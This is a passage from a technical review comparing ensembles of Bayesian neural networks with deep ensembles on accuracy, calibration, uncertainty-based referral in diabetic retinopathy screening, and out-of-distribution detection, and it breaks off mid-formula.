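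Cobb, Himes and colleagues (2019) ran an early test in astronomy. In *An Ensemble of Bayesian Neural Networks for Exoplanetary Atmospheric Retrieval*, they trained networks to infer the temperature, cloudiness and three gas abundances of a planet's atmosphere from the starlight passing through it. They used 100,000 simulated spectra with 13 wavelength channels each and kept 20,000 of them for testing. Each network used concrete dropout, a version of Monte Carlo dropout that learns its dropout rates during training. An ensemble of five networks gave more accurate estimates than a single one and, in the authors' judgement, more robust uncertainties. Adding more networks brought smaller and smaller improvements.

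The result for accuracy is more convincing than the one for uncertainty. Each network outputs a Gaussian over the five quantities. For a single network, Cobb and colleagues average the parameters of this Gaussian over the dropout samples, which throws away the disagreement among those samples. The ensemble's covariance does include disagreement, because it adds the spread of the members' means $\mu_k$ to their average covariance:

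$$\Sigma_{\mathrm{ens}} = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Sigma_k + \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\bar\mu)(\mu_k-\bar\mu)^\top$$

Only the ensemble's uncertainty estimate therefore included a term for epistemic uncertainty. A single network might have come closer to the ensemble if its estimate had included the disagreement among its own samples.

### Wildlife, satellite images and cells

Seligmann and colleagues ran a much broader comparison. They ensembled five single-mode approximations: Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, mean-field variational inference and iVON. The last of these also fits an independent Gaussian to each weight, but uses curvature information to do so. They tested the methods on six WILDS datasets, four of which consist of images:

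- iWildCam has photographs from wildlife cameras, and the task is to recognise 182 animal species. The test images come from cameras in new locations.
- FMoW has satellite images of 62 kinds of buildings and land use, with test images from different years.
- RxRx1 has microscope images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments. The test images come from new experimental batches.
- PovertyMap has satellite images of places in Africa, and the task is to predict how wealthy each place is.

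The other two datasets contain text, and ensembling fine-tuned language models on them brought almost no benefit, which a later section discusses. All the image ensembles had five members, and the Bayesian methods used ten weight samples per prediction. On the three classification tasks, the variational methods treated only the final layer's weights as uncertain.

The table gives the iWildCam results on new camera locations. The single network's result is before each arrow, and the ensemble's is after it. Signed calibration errors are in percentage points, and negative values mean overconfidence.

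| Method | Accuracy (%) | Signed calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.8 → 75.2 | −14.0 → −1.5 | 1.514 → 1.068 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.0 → 76.3 | −13.8 → −0.8 | 1.461 → 1.026 |
| SWAG | 73.3 → 76.2 | −11.7 → −3.3 | 1.317 → 1.009 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 69.4 → 73.9 | −5.2 → +4.6 | 1.567 → 1.197 |
| Last-layer mean-field | 71.8 → 74.8 | −9.3 → −1.2 | 1.543 → 1.164 |
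| Last-layer iVON | 72.5 → 76.3 | −8.4 → +1.1 | 1.331 → 1.036 |

Ensembling raised every method's accuracy by about three to five points and removed most of the overconfidence. But the ordinary network gained as much as the Bayesian ones, so most of the improvement comes from having five networks. The best Bayesian ensembles beat the deep ensemble by about one point of accuracy and 0.06 in NLL, while the Laplace and mean-field ensembles had a worse NLL than the deep ensemble. SWAG stood out on the F1 score averaged over species, which gives rare animals as much weight as common ones. Its score rose from 0.302 to 0.337 with ensembling, compared with 0.312 for the deep ensemble.

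The results on satellite images were similar, though performance was lower. Ensembling raised average accuracy from 51.5% to 57.1% for dropout and from 52.0% to 57.0% for SWAG, while the deep ensemble reached 56.9%. Overconfidence fell from between 33 and 35 points to about 12. In the geographical region where the models did worst, the dropout ensemble was still overconfident by 25 points, down from 52, so an ensemble's confidence can be unsafe to rely on even when it is far better calibrated than a single BNN's.

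Laplace gained the most from ensembling on this dataset, going from 37.1% to 51.7%, but only because the single models were so poor. Using 100 weight samples instead of ten did not improve them, so the problem was the approximation itself. Averaging five Laplace models only brought the result back to the level of one ordinary network, 51.8%.

On the cell images, which are very hard to classify, ensembling raised accuracy from 8.3% to 12.1% for dropout and from 8.6% to 12.6% for SWAG. The deep ensemble reached 12.2% and had the lowest NLL of the three. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that Bayesian members add only a little to an ensemble of image classifiers. The next section covers a later study by Jordahn and colleagues that directly compares ensembles with and without Bayesian members.

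PovertyMap is a regression task, so good calibration means, for example, that a 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. Seligmann and colleagues compare stated with observed coverage at several levels and average the signed differences. Ensembling improved this average from −38.6 to −28.0 points for SWAG, from −38.7 to −26.5 for Laplace and from −31.6 to −27.1 for dropout. Mean-field variational inference improved least, from −33.3 to −30.9. It was one of the better-calibrated single methods but made the worst-calibrated ensemble, so the calibration of single networks is a poor guide to which method to ensemble.

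The correlation between predicted and actual wealth was also slightly higher after ensembling, for example 0.512 instead of 0.473 for SWAG. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.08, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the single network is already cautious

Averaging can overcorrect for overconfidence. In the Laplace row of the iWildCam table, the single network was overconfident by 5.2 points and the ensemble was underconfident by 4.6, so the ensemble's calibration was hardly better. This effect of averaging, described in the previous section, is stronger on familiar data, where single BNNs are often underconfident already.

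Seligmann and colleagues also trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, using 50 weight samples per prediction. The next table gives their results on ordinary test images, again with the single network before the arrow. Its last two columns give the total variation between the predictions and those of HMC, on ordinary images and on the most heavily corrupted ones. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

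| Method | Signed calibration error | NLL | Distance to HMC | Distance to HMC, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −4.5 → +0.3 | 0.296 → 0.174 | 0.172 → 0.144 | 0.390 → 0.310 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +0.7 → +3.1 | 0.216 → 0.186 | 0.132 → 0.116 | 0.277 → 0.234 |
| SWAG | +4.2 → +9.9 | 0.250 → 0.258 | 0.130 → 0.107 | 0.277 → 0.228 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −4.0 → +0.7 | 0.282 → 0.174 | 0.169 → 0.142 | 0.380 → 0.303 |
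| Mean-field | −4.6 → +1.8 | 0.387 → 0.228 | 0.161 → 0.122 | 0.353 → 0.247 |
| iVON | +2.4 → +7.7 | 0.464 → 0.388 | 0.145 → 0.107 | 0.290 → 0.224 |

Ensembling made the three overconfident methods nearly calibrated. Dropout, SWAG and iVON were already slightly underconfident, and ensembling made them more underconfident. Accuracy still rose for all six methods, for example from 92.7% to 94.1% for dropout.

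SWAG's NLL was slightly worse for the ensemble than for single networks. An ensemble's NLL can't exceed the average NLL of its members, so the members must have predicted less well than the single networks in the table, perhaps because each used fewer weight samples. The predictions also were not rescaled with a temperature, which could improve the NLL considerably for an ensemble that is underconfident by ten points.

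On heavily corrupted images, the ensembles' lower confidence mostly improved calibration. Ensembling moved the signed calibration error from −8.6 points to zero for iVON, from −14.1 to −6.9 for dropout, and from −26.8 to −11.4 for mean-field. A single SWAG model was already almost calibrated, at −1.2, and its ensemble was underconfident, at +8.2, although ensembling still lowered its NLL from 0.927 to 0.841.

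Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that ensembling raised accuracy on two image datasets but improved calibration on only one. Their method, function-space variational inference, applies the KL penalty to the network's outputs on chosen inputs instead of to its weights, so the prior can be set to give high uncertainty on unfamiliar images. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ensembling raised accuracy from 93.1% to 94.4% but worsened expected calibration error (ECE) from 1.2% to 2.0%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 95.2% and ECE improved from 3.4% to 1.3%. The single networks were much better calibrated on Fashion-MNIST, so ensembling had less room to improve calibration there.

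The results are least encouraging on small tabular datasets. On a house-price dataset, Seligmann and colleagues found that ensembling mean-field networks raised the calibration error from 3.3 to 17.2 points, all of it underconfidence, while the squared error fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. On a building energy-use dataset, the same method's calibration error rose from 5.5 to 21.0 points. Ensembling SWAG increased even the squared error on house prices, from 6.0 to 7.1.

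### Closer to HMC, but not necessarily better

On CIFAR-10, ensembling improved the approximation of the posterior. Every method's predictions were closer to those of HMC when ensembled, with and without corruption (last two columns of the table). The iVON and SWAG ensembles came closest. Single dropout and SWAG networks were also closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was, so for this purpose, modelling the region around one solution mattered more than combining point estimates of several solutions.

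But a close match to HMC does not mean good predictions. On the ordinary images, HMC had an accuracy of 90.3% and an NLL of 0.320, while the deep ensemble had 94.4% and 0.174. The iVON ensemble tied for the closest match to HMC but was only 88.1% accurate. On the most corrupted images, HMC was right 59.2% of the time and a single ordinary network 68.9%. The deep ensemble is the better choice here for someone who only wants reliable predictions, even though it approximates the posterior less well than the iVON ensemble.

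The two ensembles may match HMC on ordinary images partly because they share its underconfidence, which was 6.8 points there. That can't be the whole explanation, because under heavy corruption HMC became overconfident by 5.4 points and the same two ensembles were still the closest to it.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that critics have questioned the HMC reference, because different HMC chains agree too little in their predictions to represent the true posterior faithfully. Two methods can also make similar predictions from quite different distributions over weights. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that ensembling brings the predictions closer to those of a long HMC run, but weaker evidence that it brings the approximation closer to the true posterior.

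### Referring uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Calibration and NLL only indirectly measure what a clinic needs from an uncertainty estimate. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) tested a more practical use in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*. A network checks photographs of retinas for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It refers the cases with the highest total uncertainty to a doctor and diagnoses the rest. If the uncertainty is informative, the network should do better on the cases it keeps.

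Band and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 more from the same source and 2,929 from India, where the patients and cameras were different. They trained six networks per method and formed ensembles of three from these. A single BNN used five weight samples and an ensemble used 15, so ensembles also had a small advantage in sampling.

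The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for diagnosis, in percent, on the cases the network kept. This AUC is calculated like the AUROC for OOD detection, but it measures how well the network tells diseased eyes from healthy ones. The table includes two methods not covered earlier. Radial variational inference is a mean-field method that draws its weight noise differently. The rank-1 method keeps one fixed weight matrix per layer and multiplies it by a random pattern built from two vectors.

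| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 → 90.3 | 91.1 → 91.7 | 92.2 → 94.2 | 80.1 → 91.2 | 55.4 → 67.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4 → 92.5 | 95.3 → 95.8 | 94.0 → 94.1 | 87.4 → 86.8 | 65.3 → 62.3 |
| Mean-field | 83.3 → 85.4 | 85.5 → 86.3 | 91.4 → 93.2 | 93.8 → 94.9 | 93.0 → 94.2 |
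| Radial | 83.2 → 84.9 | 88.9 → 91.4 | 90.7 → 91.8 | 82.0 → 78.6 | 66.4 → 60.9 |
| Function-space | 88.5 → 90.3 | 91.0 → 92.1 | 94.1 → 94.6 | 90.6 → 90.7 | 77.2 → 74.1 |
| Rank-1 | 85.6 → 89.5 | 87.1 → 88.5 | 92.5 → 94.1 | 90.1 → 94.9 | 75.1 → 92.4 |

On the American photographs, ensembling helped every method at both referral rates. Dropout was the best single method and also made the best ensemble. When the dropout ensemble referred half the cases to a doctor, its accuracy on the rest rose from 91.6% to 97.8%.

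On the Indian photographs, the dropout ensemble lost its advantage over a single network as more cases were referred. Its AUC was 0.1 points higher with no referral, 0.6 points lower with half the cases referred, and 3.0 points lower with 70% referred. Its accuracy was 0.8 points higher with no referral, equal at 50%, and half a point lower at 70%.

These differences are small compared with the noise. At 70% referral, the standard error is 1.7 points for the single network and 0.4 for the ensemble, though the ensemble's is probably too low because the ensembles share members. It is safer to conclude that the gain disappeared than that ensembling made the results worse.

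Referral itself failed, which is the larger problem. AUC on the remaining cases should rise as uncertain ones are referred to a doctor, but for dropout it fell from 94 to below 66, with or without ensembling. The networks were confidently wrong about some of the Indian patients, so those patients stayed among the cases not referred. Averaging cannot correct a confident mistake that all three members share. Some decline is normal at very high referral rates, when even cases that a network classifies correctly and confidently must be referred, but dropout's AUC had already fallen by the time half the cases were referred.

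The mean-field and rank-1 ensembles did gain in India at every referral rate. The rank-1 gain at 70% was very large but uncertain, because the single networks varied widely, with a standard error of 7.8 points. The mean-field results were steadier. Mean-field had one of the lowest AUCs on American photographs but the most useful uncertainty on Indian ones, where even a single mean-field network reached an AUC of 93.0 at 70% referral, compared with 62.3 for the dropout ensemble. The choice of method mattered much more than the number of networks, and results on familiar data did not show which method to choose.

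The failure would not have shown up in NLL, which ensembling lowered from 1.07 to 0.92 for dropout on the Indian photographs. ECE stayed at 9%. An ensemble can assign better probabilities on average without getting better at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

In a second experiment by Band and colleagues, ensembling again improved calibration but barely changed accuracy after referral. They trained the networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. Ensembling roughly halved ECE on the severe cases, from 19% to 10% for mean-field networks and from 6% to 3% for dropout. With half the severe cases referred, accuracy went from 86.7% to 87.4% for mean-field and from 99.5% to 99.4% for dropout.

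Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) reported results more favourable to ensembles in an earlier study of the same disease, *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They also trained on American photographs and tested on Indian ones. On the Indian photographs, ensembling dropout networks raised AUC from 74.0 to 77.2 with no referral and from 79.9 to 82.3 with half the cases referred. Accuracy at that referral rate rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. On American photographs, AUC rose by only 0.4 and 0.3 points.

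Ensembling still helped after the change of country in the 2019 study, but not in the later one, which extends the earlier study and shares some of its authors. The most obvious difference is the networks. Filos and colleagues used networks with about 2.5 million weights, around a tenth as many as a ResNet-50, and these diagnosed the Indian patients far less accurately. Their uncertainty was still informative, since a single dropout network improved when it referred cases, and ensembling added to that improvement. The later result is more relevant to a modern system because its networks are much stronger, but since the two studies disagree, neither result is safe to generalise to another hospital.

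Tuning may matter more than ensembling. Band and colleagues first chose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate using only American photographs. They then repeated the search with 733 labelled Indian photographs added to the validation data, but not to the training data. On the Indian test set, the AUC averaged over all referral rates rose from 79.7 to 86.1 for a single dropout network and from 79.4 to 86.9 for the ensemble. Retuning therefore raised the AUC by more than six points, while ensembling changed it by less than one.

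## Does making each member Bayesian improve on an ensemble of ordinary networks?

Making each member Bayesian often helps in a small ensemble, or when the test images are corrupted or unfamiliar. In a larger ensemble tested on familiar data, ordinary networks usually do slightly better. The three earlier studies mostly favoured Bayesian members, but two of them used at most ten members and concentrated on corrupted or unfamiliar images.

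### MultiSWAG on corrupted images

Wilson and Izmailov compared three kinds of ensemble on CIFAR-10 images damaged by 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. All three used the same small ResNet and had up to ten separately trained members. The first was a deep ensemble, and the second was MultiSWAG with 20 weight samples per member. The third, MultiSWA, used each member's average weights $w_{\mathrm{SWA}}$ without sampling.

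On heavily corrupted images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower NLL than the deep ensemble, even with ten members, and also a lower ECE. On lightly corrupted images, it helped mainly when there were few members.

MultiSWA also beat the deep ensemble, although both run one network per member. Part of MultiSWAG's advantage therefore comes from the better centre of each Gaussian, which an ensemble can use without sampling weights. Sampling around the centres lowered NLL further, especially on the most damaged images, but with ten members it raises the number of network runs per prediction from ten to 200.

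Wilson and Izmailov also tested whether MultiSWAG prevents double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. They trained ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-100, shuffling 20% of the labels in some runs. The pattern was clear in ordinary networks and weaker in single SWAG models. It disappeared with MultiSWAG, and error fell steadily as they added members. But they did not include a deep ensemble in the comparison, so combining several ordinary networks might have had the same effect.

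### Mixtures of Laplace approximations

*Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues, 2021) fits a last-layer Laplace approximation to each member of a trained deep ensemble. This gives a cleaner comparison with an ordinary ensemble than MultiSWAG does, because each Gaussian stays centred on the member's original weights and adds only a spread around them.

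The method needs no weight samples. For a given input, the Gaussian over a member's last-layer weights implies a mean $m_c$ and a variance $v_c$ for the logit of each class $c$. An approximation replaces the logit with

$$z_c = \frac{m_c}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_c/8}}$$

and the ensemble then averages the members' softmax probabilities as usual. Suppose a member gives two classes logits with means 4 and 0. Without any variance, the first class gets a probability of 0.982. If the first logit has a variance of 10, it shrinks from 4 to 1.80 and the probability drops to 0.858. The effect resembles temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input and class, except that the temperature can never be below 1.

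The formula also limits confidence on extreme inputs. Multiplying an image by larger and larger factors makes the logits of an ordinary network with ReLU units, the most common kind, grow in proportion, and its confidence approaches 100%. With the Laplace approximation, the square root of the variance grows as fast as the mean, so $z_c$ levels off. Eschenhagen and colleagues proved that the confidence of the whole mixture then stays below a limit, which is lower when the Gaussians are wider. The proof assumes a network without bias terms. The result is also only partly reassuring, because most unfamiliar photographs have the same range of pixel values as familiar ones.

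They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with five members. The table shows average confidence and the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from three sets of OOD images, both in percent.

| Method | Confidence, CIFAR-10 | Confidence, house numbers | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, classrooms | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 97.2 | 77.5 | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| Single SWAG | 95.1 | 69.3 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 88.2 |
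| Single last-layer Laplace | 94.1 | 60.5 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 90.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 | 62.8 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.5 | 57.0 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 91.1 |
| Laplace ensemble | 93.8 | 52.3 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 92.0 |

The Laplace ensemble improved on the deep ensemble's AUROC by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is several times the standard errors. MultiSWAG was 0.2 points better than the deep ensemble on house numbers and slightly worse on the other two sets, so Bayesian members do not always improve detection. When the familiar images were handwritten digits, the Laplace ensemble gained only 0.1 to 0.5 points over the deep ensemble.

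On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Laplace ensemble had the best log-likelihood and ECE at every level of severity. But averaged over all corruptions, a single Laplace network also beat a deep ensemble of ten networks on both measures, though the deep ensemble was at least as accurate. So most of the benefit probably came from lowering confidence.

The comparison favours the Laplace method. The ordinary networks had 94.8% accuracy but 97.2% average confidence. Eschenhagen and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussians so that average confidence on 2,000 images from the test set was slightly above 94%, but they made no such correction to the deep ensemble. Fitting one temperature to the ensemble's averaged predictions would have been the natural comparison, and could have closed much of the gap in log-likelihood and ECE. This objection applies less to the AUROC results, because lowering every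 confidence by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

On corrupted ImageNet, three-member Laplace and deep ensembles had nearly the same accuracy and log-likelihood. The Laplace ensemble was better calibrated under severe corruption but worse under mild corruption, where it was underconfident.

### Fifty dropout networks

Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, give a theoretical reason to prefer Bayesian members. Variational inference minimises the KL divergence to the posterior. Other things being equal, using $K$ well-separated ordinary members instead of one reduces this divergence by $\log K$. Dropout reduces it further by the entropy of its random masks, which grows with the number of units. With 50 members the first reduction is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$, while dropout on 1,000 units, each switched off half the time,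 adds a reduction of $1000 \log 2 \approx 693$.

Measured by KL divergence, adding dropout helps far more than adding members. But KL divergence compares distributions over weights, and many dropout masks may lead to nearly the same prediction. Balabanov and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not necessarily improve accuracy or calibration.

They then compared an ensemble of 50 ordinary ResNets with one of 50 dropout ResNets. Each dropout network used one random mask per prediction, so both ensembles needed 50 network runs. In the table, the ordinary ensemble's result is before each arrow and the dropout ensemble's result is after it.

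| Test images | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.8 → 90.8 | 2.8 → 5.7 | 0.339 → 0.301 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 78.5 → 76.3 | 4.2 → 6.4 | 0.647 → 0.713 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8 → 68.5 | 15.7 → 12.4 | 1.477 → 1.167 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 49.3 → 48.4 | 11.5 → 8.9 | 2.067 → 2.115 |

The dropout ensemble also detected OOD inputs better, with scores of 85.5 instead of 83.7 for CIFAR-10 and 73.5 instead of 71.5 for CIFAR-100. But its NLL was lower on familiar images and higher on corrupted ones, which is almost the reverse of MultiSWAG's pattern.

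A likely cause is that Balabanov and colleagues chose the dropout rates to match HMC instead of to predict well. The dropout ensemble did match HMC more closely, picking the same class for 94.1% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92.5% for the ordinary ensemble. But HMC's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 was only 71.0%, so matching it more closely brought some of the same weakness on corrupted images.

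It is also doubtful that averaging over weight samples produced the gains on familiar images, because using more than one mask per network changed the results only slightly. The improvement must therefore come mostly from training with dropout, which helps prevent overfitting. The ordinary ensemble had a lot of room to improve, since its 88.8% is well below the 94.4% that Seligmann and colleagues got from a deep ensemble of small ResNets. Balabanov and colleagues took the weight decay from the Bayesian formulation and did not stop training early. Dropout might add much less to ordinary networks tuned for accuracy.

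In a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane, ensembles of 1,024 small networks with standard dropout matched HMC less well than ensembles of ordinary networks did. A new variant, which randomly switches each unit between two trained sets of weights, matched HMC about 10% better on average. This advantage nearly vanished on familiar inputs when the classes overlapped heavily, so the right kind of randomness evidently depends on the task.

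### Ordinary networks overtake as the ensemble grows

Jordahn and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether Bayesian members improve an ensemble. They trained each model 30 times and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SST-2 (film reviews to classify as positive or negative) and QM9 (small molecules whose properties the network predicts).

They added uncertainty to the trained members in three main ways, which were SWAG, last-layer Laplace, and refining an approximate posterior with a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a learned, invertible transformation that can turn a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution.

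The Bayesian versions generally did better with one or two members, but deep ensembles did better on familiar data with about ten or more. The table shows this shift on CIFAR-100, with log predictive density converted to NLL, so lower is better.

| Members | Ordinary networks | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 |

A single SWAG model had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) 0.062 lower than a single ordinary network. With five members, SWAG no longer had an advantage, and with 20, the ordinary networks' NLL was lower by 0.017. Going from one member to 20 lowered NLL by 0.267 for ordinary networks but only 0.188 for SWAG.

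The final difference is small. An NLL of 0.755 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 47.0% for the correct class, and 0.772 corresponds to 46.2%. The difference is also hard to estimate precisely, because any two ensembles of 20 drawn from the same 30 networks share at least ten members. Even if the two methods tied, the ordinary networks would be preferable, because they need 20 network runs per prediction and the SWAG ensemble uses 200.

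Calibration can get worse as an ensemble grows. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary networks' ECE fell from 6.6% for one network to 1.9% for two, then rose to 4.9% for 20. Averaging two networks probably cancelled most of the overconfidence, and averaging 20 probably made the ensemble underconfident. Choosing the ensemble size by ECE alone would mean stopping at two, even though NLL kept improving.

Jordahn and colleagues checked several ways in which the Bayesian ensembles might have been at an unfair disadvantage:

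- **Too few weight samples.** They tried totals larger than the usual 200.
- **Equal mixing weights.** If a few Bayesian members are poor, giving every member a weight of $1/K$ could hold back the rest. They learned the weights instead.
- **Gaussians that are too wide.** They shrank each member's covariance, which moves the ensemble gradually towards one made of fixed networks.
- **The wrong centre.** They also tested the SWA averages without sampling.

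None of this made large Bayesian ensembles clearly better on familiar data. The result for mixing weights is consistent with what Eschenhagen and colleagues found. They considered weighting each member by its marginal likelihood, the probability $p(D)$ it assigns to the training data, but kept equal weights because the values barely differed between members.

Monte Carlo dropout was an exception on SST-2 and QM9, where the ordinary ensembles did not overtake it. Dropout also affects training, so this result does not necessarily mean that its weight samples were useful. The networks may have overfitted less, as in the experiment with 50 dropout networks.

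The Bayesian ensembles kept an advantage in OOD detection, but those that were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs made worse predictions on familiar ones. This trade-off makes sense because spread around each solution lowers confidence everywhere, though usually more on unfamiliar inputs. A slightly higher NLL on familiar inputs might be acceptable in a system that passes unfamiliar ones to a person, but it has no benefit in a system that receives only familiar inputs.

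### Why would more Bayesian members do worse?

One possible explanation is that the Gaussians are too crude, because a Gaussian around a good solution also covers weights that predict poorly. Sampling those weights makes the predictions worse but also less confident, which can be a net benefit for a single overconfident network. In an ensemble, averaging over members already lowers confidence, so the poor samples may do more harm than good.

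The normalizing flow is some evidence against this explanation, because it allows more flexible shapes and still did not fix the problem in large ensembles. The evidence is not conclusive, since a flow fitted to a limited set of weights could still miss much of the posterior's shape.

A more convincing explanation is that Jordahn and colleagues tuned the members one at a time. A spread that makes one network well calibrated is too large once 20 such networks are averaged. Rahaman and Thiery saw the same reversal on CIFAR-100 without any Bayesian inference. Rescaling each network separately improved the NLL of single networks but worsened the ensemble's. Both changes were larger than the corresponding differences between SWAG and ordinary networks, so underconfidence alone could plausibly account for the reversal.

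If that is right, the remedy is to choose the spread for the whole ensemble. Eschenhagen and colleagues did this by tuning a single prior precision, which controls the spread of the Gaussians, for all members. Shrinking the covariance has a similar effect. As the covariance approaches zero, a Laplace ensemble becomes the original deep ensemble, so a well-chosen spread should at least avoid a loss. It may not bring a gain, however, and the shrinking test by Jordahn and colleagues gives little reason to expect a large one on familiar data. A fair test would also fit a temperature to both ensembles after averaging.

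The prior could be at fault too, since researchers usually choose a simple Gaussian for convenience. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* that where many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, the prior determines how the posterior divides its probability among them. Large networks have many such settings. With a poor prior, a more faithful approximation of the posterior could therefore predict worse. HMC was less accurate than a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, which gives this some support.

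Bayesian members can make an ensemble worse for these three reasons, but they might also simply add little, because samples near one solution differ less than separate training runs do, as Fort and colleagues found. Wilson and Izmailov illustrated this with a small regression problem, using 200 HMC chains as the reference. As they added networks to a deep ensemble, up to 50, its predictions quickly approached the reference. Predictions from mean-field variational inference stayed about equally far away however many samples they drew, and were much too confident in the gaps between clusters of data.

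There also seem to be a very large number of different solutions. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* notes that even ensemble methods guaranteed in theory to converge to the posterior do not beat simple deep ensembles, and suggests that the large number of modes may be why. If 20 random starts find 20 useful and different solutions, there is little need to explore around them more carefully.

*Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* points out that a method's label is irrelevant to how well it approximates the Bayesian prediction. If a deep ensemble comes closer to that prediction than a method called Bayesian, its success is not evidence against Bayesian inference. But a closer approximation can also predict worse, as Seligmann and colleagues' SWAG ensembles did on CIFAR-10.

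### How much do the studies disagree?

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. MultiSWAG's advantages were clearest under heavy corruption and, when corruption was milder, in ensembles with few members. The Laplace mixtures used three or five members, and their main gains were on corrupted or out-of-distribution (OOD) images. Jordahn and colleagues also found that Bayesian members help in small ensembles and with OOD detection. Their new result concerns large ensembles on familiar data, which the other two studies hardly tested.

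Seligmann and colleagues found small and inconsistent differences with five members. This also fits, since ensembles of ordinary networks caught up with ensembles of Bayesian ones on CIFAR-100 at about that size.

Balabanov and colleagues' results do conflict with the other evidence. On familiar CIFAR images, their 50 dropout networks beat 50 ordinary ones by a wide margin. But their ordinary networks were weak and the benefit hardly depended on averaging over dropout masks, so this result is better evidence for dropout as a training method than for Bayesian members. They also found that MultiSWA had a slightly worse NLL than an ordinary ensemble, the opposite of Wilson and Izmailov's result. However, they reported the MultiSWA settings that came closest to HMC, which may not be the settings that predict best.

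*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026), a follow-up on a different kind of model, reports results that agree with those of Jordahn and colleagues. It tests networks that are trained in advance on many datasets and then make predictions for a new table of data by taking its labelled rows as input. Deep ensembles of these networks had better accuracy and log predictive density than their average member at every model size and number of rows tested. With 1,000 rows, an ensemble roughly matched a single network of the next larger size.

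The study also ran two samplers from each member of the ensemble to explore the posterior around it. These samplers do not assume a Gaussian shape, so the outcome cannot be due to a crude Gaussian approximation. Both removed some of the error that averaging can remove, but less than a plain deep ensemble did. With the same compute for prediction, the plain ensemble achieved most of the possible gain and had no sampler settings to tune. In another test with eight full-size networks, the ensemble still outperformed its average member after every stage of training, even as the individual networks improved.

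## Do these ensembles recognise inputs unlike their training data?

Ensembles of Bayesian neural networks often recognise inputs unlike their training data better than single networks do, but neither ensembling nor Bayesian averaging guarantees this. The question also combines two tasks that need different behaviour from a network.

### Inputs with a right answer and inputs without one

A network trained to tell cats from dogs may receive a blurred photograph of a cat, which is an example of covariate shift. The right answer is still "cat", so the network should give it, perhaps with slightly lower confidence. Accuracy and calibration on corrupted images measure this ability. The network may also receive a photograph of an aeroplane, which is an example of semantic shift. Both of its possible answers are then wrong, so the only useful response is to flag the image. AUROC on images from new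 classes measures how well the network distinguishes them from images of cats and dogs.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show that improving a network's detection of unfamiliar inputs can reduce its accuracy under covariate shift. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure, which teaches a network to give all classes equal probability on a set of unrelated images. The network became better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar images, but its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. It had learned to give uncertain predictions for unusual images, including ones it could otherwise have classified.

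### Why Bayesian averaging need not flag unfamiliar inputs

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* presents BNNs and ensembles as detectors of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because epistemic uncertainty should be highest where there are no training data. This assumes that the networks with high posterior probability agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. They will mostly agree on familiar inputs because they all fit the data, but Bayes' rule does not guarantee that they will disagree on unfamiliar ones.

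Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, give a simple counterexample. If only two functions are possible and they differ at every input, then once the data determine which is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs unlike the training data.

Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so the three also studied infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. With a suitably scaled prior on the weights, a network's prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. In a Gaussian process, the function's values at any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. For training inputs $X$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance at a new input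 $x$ is

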